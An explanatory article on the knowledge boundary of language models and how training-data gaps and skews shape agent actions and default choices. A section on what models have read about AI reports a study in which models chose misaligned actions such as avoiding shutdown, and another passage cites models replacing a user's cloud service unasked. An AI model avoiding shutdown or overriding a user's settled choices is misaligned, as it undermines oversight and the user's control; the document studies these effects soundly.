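# The knowledge boundary of language models and its effects on agent behaviour

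## What the knowledge boundary is

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, and in the process it picks up facts such as capitals, dates, drug doses and programming commands. The training text leaves out other facts, and some of what the model learns is wrong or has since gone out of date. The *knowledge boundary* of a model is the line between what it knows from training and what it does not know. Much of the research on this boundary uses quiz-style questions. The boundary now matters more in practice because developers run the same models as agents, which edit files, place orders and query databases, so a gap in a model's knowledge can lead to a harmful action as well as a false statement.

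### From training text to action

Pre-training is the first and largest stage in making a language model. The training program takes a passage, has the model predict the next piece of text, and slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, to make the piece that actually followed more probable. Anything the model retains about a rock band or a software library is stored in these weights. *Parametric knowledge* is everything the model can produce from the weights alone, without documents, tools or observations. The weights normally stay fixed after training, even as the world changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three consequences: confident false statements about matters beyond the knowledge boundary, ignorance of events after the training text ends, and limited knowledge of private or specialised material such as a company's own code.

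New information reaches a finished model through its *context*, the text in front of it at the moment it answers: instructions, documents, earlier messages, search results. The same guide writes the difference as two probabilities. Let $q$ be a question, $a$ an answer and $\theta$ the weights. From parametric knowledge alone, the model gives the answer with probability $P_\theta(a \mid q)$. If a search step first fetches a document $d$ with probability $P_{\text{ret}}(d \mid q)$, the probability of the answer becomes

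$$\sum_d P_\theta(a \mid q, d)\, P_{\text{ret}}(d \mid q).$$

The weights appear in both expressions. A document adds to what the model learned without erasing it, and the model can still misread the document or rely on it too little.

An *agent* is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Whatever it acts on and observes (a game, a codebase, a website, a market) is its *environment*. The model itself still only writes text. As *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) describes, it writes a snippet in a fixed format that names a tool and its parameters, and the output of the tool comes back into the context. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, use the word *harness* for the software that runs the tools and keeps the loop going. A single turn of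 the loop looks like this in the notation of *From Storage to Experience* (2026):

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t)$$

Here $I$ stands for the fixed instructions, $o_t$ for the latest observation, $m_t$ for anything the harness has fetched from stored memory, and $a_t$ for the action the model picks. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) write a whole run as a sequence of alternating observations and actions, $(o_0, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_k, o_k)$. An agent repairing a program might see a failing test ($o_0$), open a file ($a_1$), read its contents ($o_1$), change a line ($a_2$) and look at the new test result ($o_2$). Parametric knowledge affects every action, because $\theta$ shapes judgements such as which file looks suspicious, which functions exist and what a healthy result looks like.

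### Three boundaries and four types of knowledge

In *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) replace the phrase "what the model knows", which is too vague to test, with three nested boundaries. They start from a piece of knowledge $k$ and the set $Q_k$ of all question-and-answer pairs that express it. This set is large because people can ask for the same fact in many ways, so a tester tries only a subset, $\hat{Q}_k$.

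- The *outward* boundary encloses what the model answers correctly under every phrasing the tester tried.
- The *parametric* boundary encloses what the weights hold, in the sense that at least one phrasing in $Q_k$, tried or untried, brings out the right answer.
- The *universal* boundary encloses everything that humans know and can express as a question with an answer.

Answering correctly means that the model gives the right answer a probability above some threshold $\epsilon$. The three boundaries divide knowledge into four types:

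- Prompt-agnostic known knowledge comes out whatever the wording: $P_\theta(a \mid q) > \epsilon$ for all $(q,a)$ in $\hat{Q}_k$.
- Prompt-sensitive known knowledge comes out under some wordings only: $P_\theta(a \mid q) > \epsilon$ for at least one pair in $Q_k$, and $P_\theta(a \mid q) < \epsilon$ for at least one pair in $\hat{Q}_k$.
- Model-specific unknown knowledge is familiar to humans but absent from this model: $P_\theta(a \mid q) < \epsilon$ for all $(q,a)$ in $Q_k$.
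- Model-agnostic unknown knowledge is what no human knows either: $Q_k = \emptyset$.

The band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The following made-up probabilities show how likely a model might be to get this fact right.

| | Phrasing | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Where did Oasis play its first gig? | 0.82 |
| B | The first concert Oasis ever gave was at a club called … | 0.91 |
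| C | Name the venue of Oasis's debut show. | 0.77 |
| D | Which famous band made its debut at the Boardwalk? | 0.34 |
| E | A fan page says Oasis started out at Wembley. Where did the band really start? | 0.46 |

With $\epsilon = 0.5$, a tester who tries all five phrasings finds three successes and two failures, so the fact is prompt-sensitive known knowledge. A tester who tries only A, B and C sees three successes and classifies the fact as prompt-agnostic. One who tries only D and E sees two failures and may well conclude, wrongly, that the model has no knowledge of the Boardwalk. The result also depends on the threshold. At $\epsilon = 0.8$ phrasing C fails, so the tester who tries A, B and C now classifies the fact as prompt-sensitive. The fact would be model-specific unknown knowledge only if every possible phrasing, including untested ones, stayed below the threshold.

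Li and colleagues define model-agnostic unknown knowledge as what humans do not know, but they select it from a set they describe as everything humans know, so, read literally, the category is empty. They also include ambiguous and controversial questions in it, although such questions tend to have several defensible answers rather than none. The other three types of knowledge do not depend on this definition.

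### How the definitions relate to earlier ones

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced the formal idea in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*. They argued that benchmarks test each question in only one or a few wordings, so the results depend partly on the phrasing, to which models are very sensitive. To remove this dependence, they defined the boundary over all prompts. A fact lies inside if the model can answer correctly under at least one wording of it; otherwise it lies outside. They set the probability threshold $\epsilon$ above 0.5, so the right answer must be more probable than all the wrong ones together. This is, in effect, the parametric boundary. Li and colleagues added the outward boundary, which covers what a test has actually shown, and the universal boundary.

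The known/unknown quadrant, an older scheme without formulas, appears in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) and *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023). It classifies a piece of knowledge by whether the model has it and whether the model is aware of having or lacking it. Li and colleagues match their types to the quadrant as follows.

| Li and colleagues | Yin and colleagues | Quadrant |
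|---|---|---|
| Prompt-agnostic known | Prompt-agnostic | Known known |
| Prompt-sensitive known | Prompt-sensitive | Unknown known |
| Model-specific unknown | Unanswerable | Known unknown |
| Model-agnostic unknown | No separate class | Known unknown |

The right-hand column is the weak one. None of the four formulas measures awareness. A model that lacks a fact may decline to answer or may invent something, and the fact counts as model-specific unknown knowledge either way. Li and colleagues leave the "unknown unknown" undefined because, they write, researchers have hardly explored it. For an agent this is probably the cell that matters most, since an agent with no sign that a fact is missing has no reason to stop and look it up. (Methods for estimating a model's confidence are attempts to supply that sign.)

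### What a set of questions cannot settle

Under these definitions, one correct answer that is not a lucky guess shows that the weights hold a fact, but failures, however many, cannot show that the fact is absent, because another phrasing of the question might work.

The untried phrasings make a large difference to how much a model seems to know. Yin and colleagues built an algorithm that starts from a human-written question and alters it step by step to make the right answer more probable, with a penalty for drifting from the original meaning. On a set of encyclopaedic facts called KAssess, the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA2 answered 24% correctly when the tester picked one phrasing at random. The figure was 50% when success under any of the ready-made paraphrases counted, and 70% with the wordings the algorithm found. The model's weights were the same throughout.

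Such a search might simply force the model to produce the target answer. Yin and colleagues checked this with false facts, on which a sound method should rarely succeed. Their method got LLaMA2 to produce the false answer in 3.4% of cases, compared with 88% for an earlier prompt-search method that did not penalize changes in meaning. However, human judges found that only about 83% of a sample of LLaMA2 prompts from another dataset kept the original meaning, so the 70% is probably somewhat too high.

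The method of questioning also matters when investigating a model's knowledge of a whole subject. In *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to extract everything Llama-3.1-405B knew about three areas of machine learning. Repeatedly asking "What else?" soon stopped producing new statements. Dividing each area into a tree of subfields and questioning the model on every branch yielded roughly 20 times as many distinct, valid statements. Yang and colleagues therefore describe an "extractable knowledge frontier" that depends on both the model and the procedure. In *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, Wang and Lu (2026) similarly treat the model under test as a partially observable environment, whose boundary an investigator has to infer from answers that may be fabricated.

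When a strong model seems not to know a fact, it often has the fact stored but fails to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as *encoded* if the model can reproduce it in at least one context that resembles the original article, and as *known* only if the model answers all four questions about it, two in the direction of the source text and two reversed. The threshold is again 0.5. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when answering directly, and 11–12% even when they could reason at length first. Reversed questions, like phrasing D above, were harder than forward ones, except in multiple-choice form, where the model only had to recognise the answer.

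These are encyclopaedic facts from a source that model developers very likely train on, so the result may not carry over to other material. A model is unlikely to have encoded 95% of a private codebase, for example. But the finding matters for agents because they need facts while working from a half-finished plan, an error log or forty lines of code, and these contexts differ from the phrasings that testers tried. A model can correctly answer a question about a software library and still fail to use the same fact when it writes a program.

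The definitions also leave out knowledge of what an agent's actions will do, which agents depend on heavily. Li and colleagues cover only what people can express as a textual question with an answer, and they say that they do not define knowledge itself. Upreti and colleagues describe an agent's model of its world as a record of how the environment works, what the tools do, what the agent can and cannot do, and what the task requires. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) define knowledge, for their study of long tasks, as information about types of steps and how to combine them, and add that it may be tacit.

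Some of what an agent needs to know fits the question format. A manual can contain the answer to "What does this command do?", but the answer to "What will happen if I run it here, now?" depends on the machine and its current state. A tester cannot list the correct pairs $(q,a)$ in advance for environments that do not exist yet. An agent may therefore answer every test question about a tool correctly and still not know what the tool will do to the system it is working on.

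### Why a wrong belief costs an agent more

When a chatbot gives a wrong date, a reader can doubt, check or ignore it. An agent can act on its error and change its environment. Suppose an agent tidying a database wrongly believes that nothing uses a column, and deletes it. The data may be permanently lost, and every later step operates on a database without that column. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which an early mistake changes the state that later decisions start from, and flawed intermediate results return as input to further decisions.

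A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Sinha and colleagues assume that an agent gets each step right with the same probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and that it never repairs a mistake. The probability of completing $t$ steps without error is then $p^t$, and the length at which the success rate falls to $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p},$$

rounded up to a whole step.

| Reliability per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Step at which success falls below one half |
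|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 693 |

A model that is right 95% of the time does well on single questions, but as an agent, under these assumptions, it completes only about one 20-step task in three. The table also shows a more encouraging pattern, which Sinha and colleagues stress. When reliability per step is close to perfect, small improvements in it greatly increase the length of task the model can complete.

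Neither assumption is exactly true, and the independence assumption is the more misleading one for gaps in knowledge. Suppose ten steps rest on ten different facts, and the agent has each fact right with probability 0.95. All ten steps succeed with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, and most of the failed runs contain a single bad step. If all ten steps instead rest on one fact, such as the name of a function that the agent calls ten times, the run succeeds 95% of the time, and all ten steps are wrong in the other 5%. The average number of bad steps is one half in both cases, but in the second case the errors are concentrated in fewer runs.

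Chen and colleagues conclude that independent compounding is a useful baseline and not an established law, because long runs tend either to go well or to derail. Their main example is a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed and rarely recovered. Shared false beliefs would produce such a split, though the example doesn't show that they caused it.

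Not every failure on a long task comes from missing knowledge. Sinha and colleagues ruled out that cause by giving models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asking them only to look up one word per turn and keep a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns when answering without written reasoning. The models' own mistakes were part of the reason, since accuracy on later turns dropped when the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect, and in 2025 GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 such steps in a single turn. Stronger models have therefore largely stopped compounding their errors in this way. Written reasoning helps less with a false belief that the model never has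 cause to question, because careful reasoning from a false premise repeats the error at each step.

Unlike a quiz contestant, an agent running in a loop gets a result after every action. If it misremembers a function name, it usually gets an error message and can try another. Lasting harm comes from mistaken beliefs that produce no visible error, or produce one only after the damage is irreversible.

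### Too little knowledge, the wrong knowledge and too much

An agent's knowledge can be poorly suited to its task in several ways. In the simplest case, the model lacks a fact that the task requires, such as the layout of an internal website, the rules of a newly invented game, or an event after the *training cutoff* (the date at which the model's training text ends).

In other cases the model has a misleading answer. The answer may be skewed because the training text covers some products, countries or programming languages far more than others. It may be outdated, like the name of a function that a software library has since removed. Or it may be true in general but false in this environment, as when a company's test server behaves unlike any server described in the manuals. These cases fit awkwardly into the four types, which compare the model with a single correct answer without accounting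 for when or where that answer holds. They are also harder for the agent to notice during a task than missing knowledge, because it already has an answer and no evident reason to search.

A model can also have too much knowledge, when it accurately and easily recalls information that the agent's role or date should exclude. An agent testing a trading strategy on 2021 prices should not have information about what happened in 2022, and one playing an ordinary shopper should not have the product knowledge of the entire web.

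The literature uses the term "knowledge boundary" for two opposite problems, a model knowing too little for its task and a model knowing too much for its role. In work on question answering, the boundary marks where the model's knowledge ends. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024), for instance, treats awareness of the boundary as the basis for refusing questions that the model cannot answer. *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the problem of keeping a model from using knowledge that the person it simulates would not have, such as when an agent plays a filmgoer who has not heard of the film. A model that knows too little for its task has to obtain more information, while a model that knows too much for its role has to act as though it knew less, even though the knowledge is still in its weights.

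## Uneven training data and the agent's default choices

Training text covers the world unevenly. A capital city may appear in millions of documents and a village in only a few, and the web has far more Python than code in most other languages. This affects which facts a model can recall. It also affects what an agent chooses when a task doesn't specify, for example, which library to install or which stapler to buy, because the model tends to give the highest probability to options that appeared often in its training data.

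### Rare facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how a model's recall of a fact depends on the number of training documents that support it. They used software to tag the people, places and other named things in 2.1 terabytes of training text. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This count is rough, because when they checked 300 of these documents by hand, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

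Accuracy rose steeply with the number of supporting documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (weights), answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when some ten documents supported the answer, and more than 55% when ten thousand did. Human raters who had the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not inherently harder. To test the effect of supporting documents directly, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus, deleted every document that supported a sample of questions (about 30% of the corpus), and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did much worse on questions that had once had many supporting documents. Both models did poorly on questions about rare facts.

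Accuracy depends more on how often documents link the two names than on how often either name appears. Among facts with fewer than five supporting documents, the number of documents that mention only one of the names, such as Dante or Florence, no longer predicted accuracy.

A document count treats a thousand copies of one sentence the same as a thousand different sentences. Variety probably matters too, because each training step makes the model more likely to produce a fact mainly after words like those in the training passage. If the text nearly always names the band before the venue, the model gets little practice at recalling the band from the venue. This would fit Calderon and colleagues' finding that reversed questions were harder than forward ones.

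Larger models recall more rare facts, but in 2022 the improvement looked hopelessly slow. On questions with fewer than 100 supporting documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of their size, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points. Kandpal and colleagues extended the line and estimated that human-level accuracy would take more than $10^{18}$ parameters, almost six million times the size of BLOOM. (Their introduction gives $10^{15}$, which is still thousands of times larger.)

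That forecast now looks much too pessimistic, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, though they could not always recall them. The straight line was based on one family of models trained on the same data, mostly in a single pass, and developers have since changed the training data and methods as well as model size. But the two results are not directly comparable, because a sample of Wikipedia facts is weak evidence of how well models know facts that appear on only ten scattered web pages.

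Collecting more web text of the same kind may not help much with the remaining gaps. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each trivia question in five training corpora assembled by different groups, and the counts had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between corpora. A fact that is rare in one corpus is usually rare in the others, so models from different companies are likely to have many of the same gaps. Adding three retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs to the context improved accuracy at every level of rarity, most of all for rare facts, although the search method was slightly worse at finding rare facts than common ones.

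### Languages and regions

Kandpal and colleagues tested only English. A fact about an Indonesian town may be common in Indonesian text and almost absent from English text, and it is unclear how well a model can recall it when asked in English.

There is some evidence that the language of a request changes an agent's choices. In *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked three coding agents the same 60 questions about software tools in English and in Simplified Chinese. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5 and two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. The answers in Chinese differed from those in English, where Western tools made up about 96% of the Chinese models' main picks and Kimi K3 most often recommended Claude, a competitor, as the language model to build on.

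The weights were the same in both languages, so the wording of the request must have made the difference. The model may have a skew from its training data, if Chinese text made it more familiar with one set of tools and English text with another. It could also be using good judgement, since a developer who writes in Simplified Chinese probably works in mainland China, where some Western services are hard to use. Testing an English request from a developer who mentions an office in Shanghai would help to distinguish these explanations.

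Models do not always favour what their training data covers most, and they can be more optimistic about a region with thin coverage. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) describes work by Cao and colleagues, who found that models trained in the United States made more optimistic forecasts for Chinese firms and attributed this to asymmetries in the training data. One possible reason is that the English text contains less of the bad news about these firms.

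### From familiarity to a default

A quiz question has one right answer, but many tasks that people give to agents have several acceptable ones. Suppose a model gives three suitable libraries probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An agent that always takes the most probable option will use the first library every time, so a moderate lean in the probabilities becomes a uniform result. Most systems add some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, $T$. Treating the choice as a single step, the probability of option $i$ becomes

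$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ the shares stay at 60%, 30% and 10%. At $T = 0.5$ they become about 78%, 20% and 2%.

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on writing software. The open models had lower default temperatures and repeated the same libraries more often. However, raising the temperature only slightly widened the range of programming languages that GPT-4o-mini used and had no clear effect on Qwen-2.5-Coder, presumably because the usual language already had a probability close to one.

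### Libraries, programming languages and cloud services

A library is a package of ready-made code that a program can import. Twist and colleagues gave the models 525 Python tasks that did not name a library and told them to use at least one. All eight models used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib most often, the standard tools for calculation, data tables and charts. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it. The three most-used libraries stayed the same when the instructions about using libraries were softer.

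Twist and colleagues also interpret each model's use of only 32 to 39 libraries as a lack of diversity. This is weak evidence, because the reference solutions to the same tasks used only 34. The open-ended projects provide stronger evidence. When asked to start a web server, the models used Flask, released in 2010, in 88% of responses and the newer, faster-growing FastAPI in 9%. However, Flask is still a reasonable way to build a small web server.

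The choice of programming language is harder to defend. Twist and colleagues described five projects for which speed or control over memory matters and Python is usually a poor fit, and collected 100 responses per project from each of eight models. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no response used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors. When asked to recommend languages for a low-latency trading platform, seven models ranked C++ first and the other ranked Rust first, yet seven of the eight wrote the platform mostly in Python. A model's top recommendation matched the language it used most in only seven of the 40 combinations.

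So the models had the relevant knowledge, but it did not determine the code they wrote. The prompt did ask for "the initial code", and a programmer might sensibly sketch a trading platform in Python before building the fast version in C++. But the models did not treat every project this way, since some chose C or C++ for a system-level application.

Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* (July 2026) covers 810 responses from the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Fable 5, to requests such as "add caching" that named no tool. Amplifying sells this kind of benchmark to tool vendors. Fable 5 wrote its own code instead of using an existing tool in 21.4% of its picks, against 11–14% for three Claude models with an earlier training cutoff. For caching, which means storing results for quick reuse, that share rose from zero with Sonnet 4.5 to 57% with Fable 5. Every home-made cache came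 with a note naming Redis, the best-known caching tool, as the later replacement, so Fable 5 clearly had the familiar option available. It often gave a sensible reason for not using it, such as that a program running as a single process doesn't need a separate cache server. These models are old by now, and newer ones have different defaults.

An existing project also constrains the choice. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) examined 26,760 changes that coding agents had proposed to public software projects. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, which Twist and Zhang contrast with the narrow range in the earlier experiments. I don't think this shows that the models' own defaults have shifted, because the proposals came from 1,832 projects in four language groups, and most of those projects had already settled on their libraries.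 Only 1.3% of the proposals added a new dependency. The result does show that the narrow defaults seen in tasks with no existing code don't reliably predict what agents use in everyday work on established code.

Some defaults favour the company behind the model. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, built 20 programming scenarios in which several cloud providers offer comparable services. They compared models from companies with ties to a provider against control models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which have no such ties. Their measure is

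$$\delta = p_{\text{affiliated}} - p_{\text{control}},$$

where each $p$ is the share of outputs that use the provider in question. If a Google model uses Google's services 60% of the time and the controls use them 40% of the time, the excess is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the controls removes much of the effect of general popularity.

When the models wrote code in a single response, six of the ten affiliated models had a significant positive excess, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest, at 18.8 points. When that model worked as an agent and built a ten-file project, its excess rose to 39.2 points. Project size explains at most part of the increase, because Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google services in 79.0% of cases as an agent but in only 43.2% when it wrote the same ten files in one response.

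An agent's early choices also influence its later ones because they become part of its context, much as early mistakes do. In runs where Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, it also chose Google about 90% of the time in four later files with unrelated jobs, such as translation or content moderation. Catal and colleagues then supplied the first file or named its provider in the prompt. Three models mostly used that provider in the later files, and did so more often when it was the model's own.

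### Shopping and investing

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and had agents buy one of eight products with only a general instruction to use good judgement. The products were real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. Choices were concentrated, to a degree that varied by model. In the fitness-watch category, Claude Sonnet 4 bought the same Fitbit in 45% of trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it in about 25%. Some stapler brands never sold.

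To find out why, the researchers randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges. They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which product $j$ in trial $i$ has a utility $U_{ij}$ and the agent picks it with probability

$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{U_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_{ik}}}.$$

The utility adds up the effects of everything visible on the page, plus a constant $\theta_j$ for each product. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge added 1.06 to the utility, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by $e^{1.06} \approx 2.9$. This would raise a 10% chance of selection to about 24%. All three models also favoured the top row, but they differed on the columns.

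None of these effects requires the agent to have read about the product before. $\theta_j$ combines any effect of familiarity with the effects of the title, the picture and whatever else makes one product more attractive than another. A clean test would change only the brand name in a listing. Rewriting only a product's description raised its share by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so the text on the page clearly affects what agents buy. The shopping results show strong defaults but are poor evidence that pre-training caused them.

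Research on investment links models' preferences to training text more directly. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) reports that models favour well-known companies and fashionable sectors, and suggests that the cause is heavy media coverage in the training data. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) compared models' preferences across sectors, company sizes and investment styles, and found a statistically significant gap between the most and least preferred sectors in four models but not in two others. GPT-4.1 scored companies of different sizes almost equally. If exposure to financial news were enough to produce these preferences, all the models would probably show them, since all were presumably trained on a great deal of it.

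Concentration alone doesn't show that the advice is bad, because a fund that tracks the whole market also puts most of its money into large companies, which make up most of the market's value. A better test is whether the model recommends one company over another when the evidence about both is the same and only the names differ. Checking the recommendations against past returns is harder, because the model may have memorised how the shares performed.

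### What models have read about AI

Training text also describes AI systems, in news, research papers and science fiction, and many of these systems deceive people or resist being switched off. A model playing an AI assistant might draw on these descriptions when it predicts what an assistant would do.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models of 6.9 billion parameters on different text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The third and fourth were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in the third model's data and well in the fourth's. The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. One action in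 each scenario was *misaligned*, meaning it went against what the system's developers or users intended.

Most of the scenarios drew on articles and similar sources, and the invented documents described similar situations. The other 1,503 scenarios drew on textbooks and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any later training.

| Text about AI in pre-training | Article-based scenarios | Textbook-based scenarios |
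|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to scenarios that the invented documents did not cover. The effect of the bad examples was much weaker and did not carry over. With two options, the rise from 45% to 51% leaves the model's choices, on average, close to the 50% expected by chance.

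Commercial models also go through *post-training*, a later stage that uses example conversations and ratings of answers to make a model helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training included text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model whose training included extra text about badly behaved AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away, although some models that received such text only late in training showed a lasting increase in misalignment.

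The experiment is unusually good evidence of causation because the researchers controlled the pre-training text. It is less informative about agents, since the models were small, answered single multiple-choice questions, and had no tools. Leading companies also do far more extensive post-training than the researchers did. I think text about AI plausibly affects how deployed agents behave, but we can't estimate the size of that effect from these results.

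### When a default is sound

Calling a default a bias implies that it leads to worse decisions, but popularity can be a good reason to choose something. A popular library has more maintainers and more answered questions online. An agent has also seen more examples of how to use the library, so it will probably make fewer mistakes with it. For this reason, *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for an experiment on coding agents, does not compare their library choices with an even spread, which would be right only if all the candidates were equally suitable.

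The most useful way to evaluate an agent's default choice is to compare outcomes. The same agent should do the same task once with a free choice and once with each serious alternative imposed, and the tester should score every result against what the user needed. Suppose the agent produces a working program 95% of the time with a familiar library and 70% of the time with a less familiar one. If working programs are equally good either way, the familiar library is the right default. If the less familiar library makes a working program twice as valuable, its expected value is $0.70 \times 2 = 1.4$, compared with $0.95 \times 1 = 0.95$ for the familiar one, so the default is the worse choice.

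Being able to retry weakens the case for the familiar option. If the agent can test its program and make up to three independent attempts, the less familiar library works in $1 - 0.3^3$, or about 97%, of cases. Real attempts are not independent, especially when the agent relies on the same false belief about a function each time, but the gap in reliability should still shrink.

Twist and colleagues argue that well-established libraries often give more reliable code, but they did not test this by comparing results. They compared the models' choices with one reference solution per task and with the models' own recommendations. A departure from the reference solution may be harmless. For example, importing NumPy for simple arithmetic usually adds an unneeded dependency to a program that still works. The evidence of a harmful default is stronger when a model ranks C++ first for a trading platform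 and then writes Python, because that choice contradicts the model's own assessment of the requirements.

Harm is easiest to establish when one option is plainly better or the user has already decided. Allouah and colleagues offered agents listings that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the better listing in about 29% of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 15%. These are clear errors, but familiarity can't explain them because the products were otherwise the same. Catal and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which models replaced a cloud service in a user's existing code without being asked. Even if the new service is good, the replacement is hard to defend because the user had already chosen another.

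### Pre-training or later training

The retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues shows that pre-training text affects a model's recall of facts. Evidence about its effect on an agent's choices is much less direct, because most studies examine finished models whose training data and post-training are secret.

The raw web may not fully explain the preference for Python. Twist and colleagues note that Python became the language with the most contributors on GitHub, the largest public store of code, only in 2024. An even sample of that code would therefore probably produce a weaker preference for Python than the one they measured. They suspect that model developers give Python extra weight when assembling the training data, or encourage its use in post-training.

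Differences between related models also weaken the simple explanation that models choose tools according to how often they appear on the web. In Amplifying's February 2026 results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma, an established database tool, in 79% of the relevant JavaScript cases. Opus 4.6, which has the same training cutoff, always chose the newer Drizzle instead. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which share a later cutoff, agreed 95% of the time on whether to write custom code and 80% of the time on the exact tool. Models with the same cutoff can still have different training data, so these results don't prove that post-training caused the differences.

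The excess that Catal and colleagues found for a company's own services could have several causes. A company may include more of its own documentation in pre-training, or use its own services in post-training coding exercises. Catal and colleagues make no claim about the cause. Ong, in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, attributes coding agents' defaults to a mixture of training data, environment constraints, vendor influence and user settings, which seems roughly consistent with the evidence so far.

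Testing the same model before and after post-training would better separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. Tice and colleagues did this for behaviour as an AI assistant and found that both stages mattered. Researchers could do it for library choices with any open model whose developers release both versions.

### What changes a default

Asking the model to compare the options before it acts can have a large effect. Twist and colleagues repeated their five programming projects with an instruction to rank the best languages and then use the ranking. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini used the language it had ranked first in the original experiment.

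| Project | Language ranked first | Original prompt | After listing the languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent web server | Go | 2% | 98% |
| Graphical interface | JavaScript | 72% | 96% |
| Low-latency trading platform | C++ | 0% | 100% |
| Parallel processing library | C++ | 1% | 37% |
| System-level application | C | 23% | 100% |

With Qwen-2.5-Coder included, the top-ranked language became the most used in eight of ten cases, up from three. Asking the models to think step by step about the language had about the same effect. The experiment did not test whether the resulting programs were better, and an agent that is weaker in Go than in Python could lose some of the benefit of choosing Go.

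Giving the model a list is less effective. Catal and colleagues showed models each provider's documented alternatives in random order, but this did not consistently reduce the excess for the company's own services. A likely reason is that ranking languages for a trading platform makes speed relevant, whereas a menu of comparable cloud services gives the model no reason to move away from its default.

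Specific requirements work better than general warnings. In the shopping experiments, the latest models made almost no errors when the user specified a budget, a colour or a brand. Telling agents to prioritise price made them much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" badge, but telling them to ignore position did not substantially reduce the advantage of the top row. In the investment study, a prompt that asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to avoid bias lowered the Gini index of its allocations, a measure of concentration that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.13. Other changes to the prompt lowered it by 0.04 or less.

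Specifying requirements helps only if the user knows what to ask for. A user who can't say whether a project needs Python or C++ is also unlikely to notice that the agent chose badly, so for such users it makes more sense to have the agent compare the options before it writes any code.

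## Outdated knowledge in software and web tasks

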